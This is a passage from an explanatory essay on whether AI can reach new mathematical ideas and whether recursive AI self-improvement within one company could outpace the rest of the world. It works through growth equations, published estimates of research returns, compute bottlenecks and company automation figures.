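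Another reply is that old concepts may solve more problems than people expect. In March 2026 Tao said that proving the Riemann Hypothesis would probably take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. In October he still thought a proof was beyond current AI. The proof appeared five weeks later, and the scientist Tony Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can tell, it needed no new kind of mathematics. He compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person could. Zador says he is not a mathematician, and nobody understands the proof well enough to rule out a new concept in it. But if he is right, a model limited to human concepts could still solve problems that people had failed to solve for more than 160 years.

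### Useful or necessary

People, too, make many of their discoveries by recombining human ideas, as Descartes did when he joined algebra to geometry. The model that disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances did something similar when it used a branch of mathematics that people had developed but had not managed to apply to that problem. No mathematician can master every branch, so a model that has read about all of them can offer each mathematician an outside perspective. It's less of an outsider to humanity as a whole, because everything it combined came from people.

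The Go programs were more like outsiders, and Go also provides the best evidence that people needed an outsider. By Shin and colleagues' measure, professionals' decisions had hardly improved for decades before 2016, and then they improved within a few years. But professionals may have plateaued because they all learned from the same tradition. If so, a group of human players who had developed the game separately might also have helped them improve.

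Mathematicians had not reached a plateau of this kind. Of the 1,217 problems in Bloom's catalog, 565 had solutions by August 2026, and people had found many of these before AI could help. People might have needed decades longer to solve the remaining problems, and might never have solved some of them. In mathematics, machines have shown that they can reach some answers sooner, sometimes by a route that people had not tried.

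It will probably become harder to find out whether people need machines to reach certain ideas. Masullo's draft is valuable evidence partly because he wrote it without AI. As more researchers use AI from the start of a project, there will be fewer examples of what people can discover on their own.

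## Could a feedback loop inside one company outrun the rest of the world?

An AI that finds a cheaper way to train AI makes the next such discovery easier. If one company owns that AI and keeps its findings secret, the company might improve its AI faster than everyone else. Bostrom's rate formula can't show whether this will happen, because the formula is true by definition. Economists have a more specific equation for research that builds on earlier research, and people who study AI have begun to estimate the numbers in it.

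### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain why economies had not grown faster even though they employed many more researchers. Applied to AI, it reads:

progress per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much useful work it does with a fixed amount of computing power. L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

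The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them try the same things or have to wait for one another.

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers improves A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the growth rate they produce falls by about 24 percent each time A doubles.

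In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed how large this second effect can be. The number of components on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period each doubling took more than 18 times as much research effort as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, the progress that a given number of researchers makes has halved about every 13 years.

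These figures don't rule out an explosion. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times. So even though ideas became much harder to find, each doubling of effort yielded roughly five doublings of density. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment, so the return on labor alone would be lower. Better chips also did not directly supply more researchers, because chips can't do research by themselves.

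### When the software does the research

Better AI software could supply more researchers, because a company could run more of them on the same computers. The consequences follow in three steps:

1. Suppose AI does all the research. The amount of labor then depends on the computing power available to run it, C, and on how much work the software gets out of that power, so L = C × A.
2. Putting this into the growth equation gives progress per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β).
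3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β).

As the software improves, each doubling takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β, and more time if λ is smaller. The company's computers stay the same, so any acceleration comes from software alone.

Chan and colleagues define the key quantity, r, as λ/β, while Ord defines it as 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so the threshold is the same, but an r of 1.5 in one paper can be an r of 1.2 in the other. From here on, r means λ/β.

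The table works out one case on each side of the threshold. Software quality takes 12 months to double the first time in both.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 times | 1.15 times |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about 1,000 times better in both cases. By then the percentage growth rate has quadrupled in the first column and fallen to a quarter of its starting value in the second.

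### Estimates of the returns

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for three areas of AI by comparing growth in research effort, measured by the number of published papers, with improvements in software. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold, but the 90 percent ranges are wide: 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning.

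Other estimates are near or above the threshold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists 0.83 for computer chess and a range of 1 to 4 from Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models rely on residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind these models. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. The growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

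Chan and colleagues project the speed of progress from the paper-based estimates by averaging the three areas, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They assume that software efficiency now doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

This projection should be treated with caution because its λ of 1.40 may reflect poor data. That value means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas the usual reading of the equation allows at most twice. Although the ratio of λ to β, r, determines whether progress accelerates, how quickly it does so depends on the difference between them. If both exponents were half as large, r would be unchanged, but the same tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months.

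### Running out of computing power

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for running AI. A million extra researchers may not help much if they all have to wait for the same machines.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out how this changes the threshold. If careful thought can easily replace experiments, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. In an intermediate case, λ times labor's share of the research budget must exceed β. If thought can't readily replace experiments, growth explodes only if β is below zero, which would mean ideas become easier to find as AI improves. They consider this fairly implausible.

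Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at a leading AI company and labor for the other third. In the intermediate case, this already cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value. Even the estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, so none of their central estimates supports an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily labor replaces computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and 0 when it can't replace it at all. Their two estimates contradict each other:

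- When they counted total computing power, the elasticity was 2.58. Computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' pay, and companies responded by buying far more of it per employee.
- When they counted how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models had grown so much that each of these experiments cost more than before, even though computing was cheaper.

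Neither estimate is reliable, because both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and on the assumption that research always used a third as much computing power as training, a figure taken from a report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because this assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance.

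The dispute is largely about whether small experiments show what will work at large scale. If they do, researchers can test thousands of ideas with little compute. Chan and colleagues note that developers can already predict some results from very small models. But many past improvements only helped at large scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for a factor of 2,700, which leaves only about 2.6 for everything else. If developers had been unable to build larger models, they might have gained very little from most of these ideas. A company limited to its existing computers might therefore improve its software more slowly than the historical record suggests.

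A limit on computing power could still leave room for a large temporary acceleration. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a formula that, for one choice of numbers, caps the speedup in software progress at about 30 times, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. At that speed, a year of progress would take about 12 days.

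### The tasks people still do

The calculation so far assumes that AI does all the research. If people still do part of it, they may hold up the rest, as slow experiments can. If they do a tenth of the work at their usual pace, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many AI researchers the company adds.

The usual growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates two kinds of progress in the equation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing power.

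An explosion needs capability and efficiency to improve quickly together. People become the bottleneck if capability lags, and if efficiency lags, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI researchers over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates that each year the same computing power does about 2.5 times as much AI work as the year before, while research staff at leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency therefore doubles about 1.07 times for each doubling of research effort, barely above the threshold of 1. The corresponding figure for capability is 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete and an assumption about how much research work consists of long tasks.

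Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Only the capability condition held in 37 percent, only the efficiency condition in 7 percent, and neither in 7 percent. Tadepalli stresses that 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because that figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. None of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 percent of the fastest fifth did. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress range from about 9 percent to more than 200 percent a year. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which probably makes an explosion look too easy. On the other hand, it gives little weight to the possibility that AI might become much better than any person at choosing what to study.

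### How long each round takes

The growth equation models progress as continuous, but a new AI model has to exist before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time between rounds of improvement the "generation time" and shows that it matters more than the size of each improvement.

In an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Computer speed becomes infinite after four years, just as Bostrom's formula with falling recalcitrance reaches infinity at a fixed date. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shrink toward zero fast enough. If every round must take at least some fixed time, growth stays finite however much each round adds.

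Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. At that pace, a company could complete four rounds a year. If each round doubled its AI's ability, the AI would improve 16-fold in a year. That is slower than the equation predicts once progress has accelerated. In their projection, the ninth doubling would take only about two weeks. They suggest that developers could get around the limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, though nobody knows how far that can go.

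The length of a round also affects competitors. Suppose two companies' AI systems both double in ability every week on average, but one improves every week while the other improves once every three months, by a factor of about 8,000. A rival that obtains the second company's current model has up to three months before that company produces a better one. Ord recommends that leading companies report their generation times, especially for the longest stages of training.

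### What the companies' figures show

AI already does much of the work at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26 percent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March.

Neither figure measures how much faster AI improves. Programmers may accept a lot of AI-written code and still spend most of their time deciding what to build. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did everything else at their old pace, research would go only about 35 percent faster. It could speed up more if AI also did useful work that nobody had time for.

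Outsiders can't check the 26 percent either. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic sorted its work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken it over, but published only the totals. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that no AI system can yet design and develop its successor by itself, and that this is not inevitable.

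Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is already strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computers. They add up two effects of better software on further improvement. The first is direct, as earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. The second is that better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI improves the software faster.

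A link's strength is the percentage change in the result when the cause rises by 1 percent. Suppose the direct effect has a strength of 0.6 and each of the two links in the loop through AI has a strength of 0.5. Multiplying the two links gives the loop a strength of 0.25, and adding the direct effect brings the total to 0.85. Progress accelerates by itself only if the total exceeds 1, so here it would gradually slow down. If AI became better at research and the last link rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the total would be 1.05, and progress would accelerate.

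Cunningham and colleagues apply this to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI models' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has added around 9 percent. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by about 2.4, short of the required 4. By this estimate the loop does not yet sustain itself, though it has been getting stronger.

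The 9 percent rests partly on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which can be badly wrong. Joel Becker and colleagues tested 16 experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster, but they took 19 percent longer with it. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may still misjudge their effect. In a note for the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's team call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

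### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad gives several reasons to doubt that such growth would last. Two of them, that good ideas become harder to find and that any process runs into bottlenecks, now appear in the equations as β and the limit on computing power. The equations show how strong these effects would have to be to prevent an explosion, but they don't refute the objections. Current measurements can't determine whether the effects are that strong.

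Thorstad also argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders have offered fairly short arguments. The recent estimates partly answer this, because they identify a mechanism and measure some of its parts. But an estimate based on paper counts or 27 observations is hardly extraordinary evidence, so his demand is still a good reason not to expect an explosion.

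He also objects that engineers can't keep shrinking components that are already only a few dozen atoms across. This physical limit matters less for a software explosion, which could happen on existing chips. But software must have limits too. Ord points out that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what other designs could achieve with the same computing power. Nobody knows how far current software is from such a limit, so the limit could stop an acceleration early or only after an enormous gain.

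One of Thorstad's objections is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has grown exponentially, while chess programs' ratings have risen by roughly the same number of points each year. Ord replies that whether this growth looks slow depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of about 10 to 1, and a player rated 800 points above has odds of about 100 to 1. A steady rise in rating therefore means exponential growth in the odds of winning.

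Ord's reply shows that chess ratings can't establish that intelligence grows slowly, but it doesn't show that intelligence grows quickly, because the odds of winning a chess game are no better a measure of research ability. The feedback loop depends on how much sooner the next discovery comes, which neither scale measures.

### The rest of the world

A company whose research accelerated would outrun the rest of the world only if its rivals could not do the same. So far, leads have been short. OpenAI's GPT-4 was widely considered the best model for about a year after its release in March 2023, but since then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have overtaken one another several times. Epoch AI estimated in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) that models anyone can download were four months behind the best closed ones.

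A four-month lead would matter far more if progress accelerated. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve as in Chan and colleagues' projection, with the follower always four months behind. At the start, the leader's software is about 1.6 times as good as the follower's. About 17 months later, when progress is ten times as fast, it is about 18 times as good, because much more progress now happens in four months. If λ were smaller than β, the same lead would matter less every year.

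The follower might also fall further behind. Rivals catch up partly by studying released models, reading papers and hiring one another's staff. If a company uses its best model only for its own research, rivals have less to study and would have to make more of the discoveries themselves. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders noticing.

But the rest of the world also has more computers. Suppose a leader has a fifth of the computing power used for AI research, while everyone else has the rest and shares every discovery. With a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.4, the others would improve about 2.3 times as fast if both sides started with equally good software. The leader would match their growth rate only if its software were already 64 times as good as theirs.

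If the others were instead four companies that each had as much computing power as the leader but shared nothing, a small head start would be enough for the leader to pull away. So whether one company can outrun the rest depends heavily on how much its rivals learn from one another.

Better software alone may not take the leading company very far. Once the easy improvements run out, it would need more chips, power stations and data, most of which other companies supply. Chan and colleagues note that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. That might give a rival time to close a gap that had opened in months.

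### A workforce of copies

These models describe a very large group of researchers, even though they are about a single company. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power for its models to produce about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. AI models have used about 500,000 tokens per research task of up to eight hours, so 10 trillion would cover the daily work of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives 2 million to 200 million.

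OpenAI would have to shut down its products to put all of them to work on research, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. Even so, a workforce of this size would be far larger than the few thousand researchers a leading company employs.

L in the growth equation counts labor. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the software gets better at supplying workers, who need not become any cleverer. He regards this as a rough lower bound, since a company could also make its AI more intelligent. But nobody has measured how much faster research would go if each researcher were twice as intelligent, and without that figure the equation can't show what would happen if the company used all its computing power for one enormous mind.

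The value of identical copies also affects the result through λ. Existing estimates of λ come from human researchers, who differ in training, knowledge and taste. A million copies of one model might coordinate better than people do, which would raise λ, or they might keep producing the same ideas, which would lower it. If β is 0.4, a fall in λ from 0.6 to 0.35 would turn an acceleration into a slowdown.
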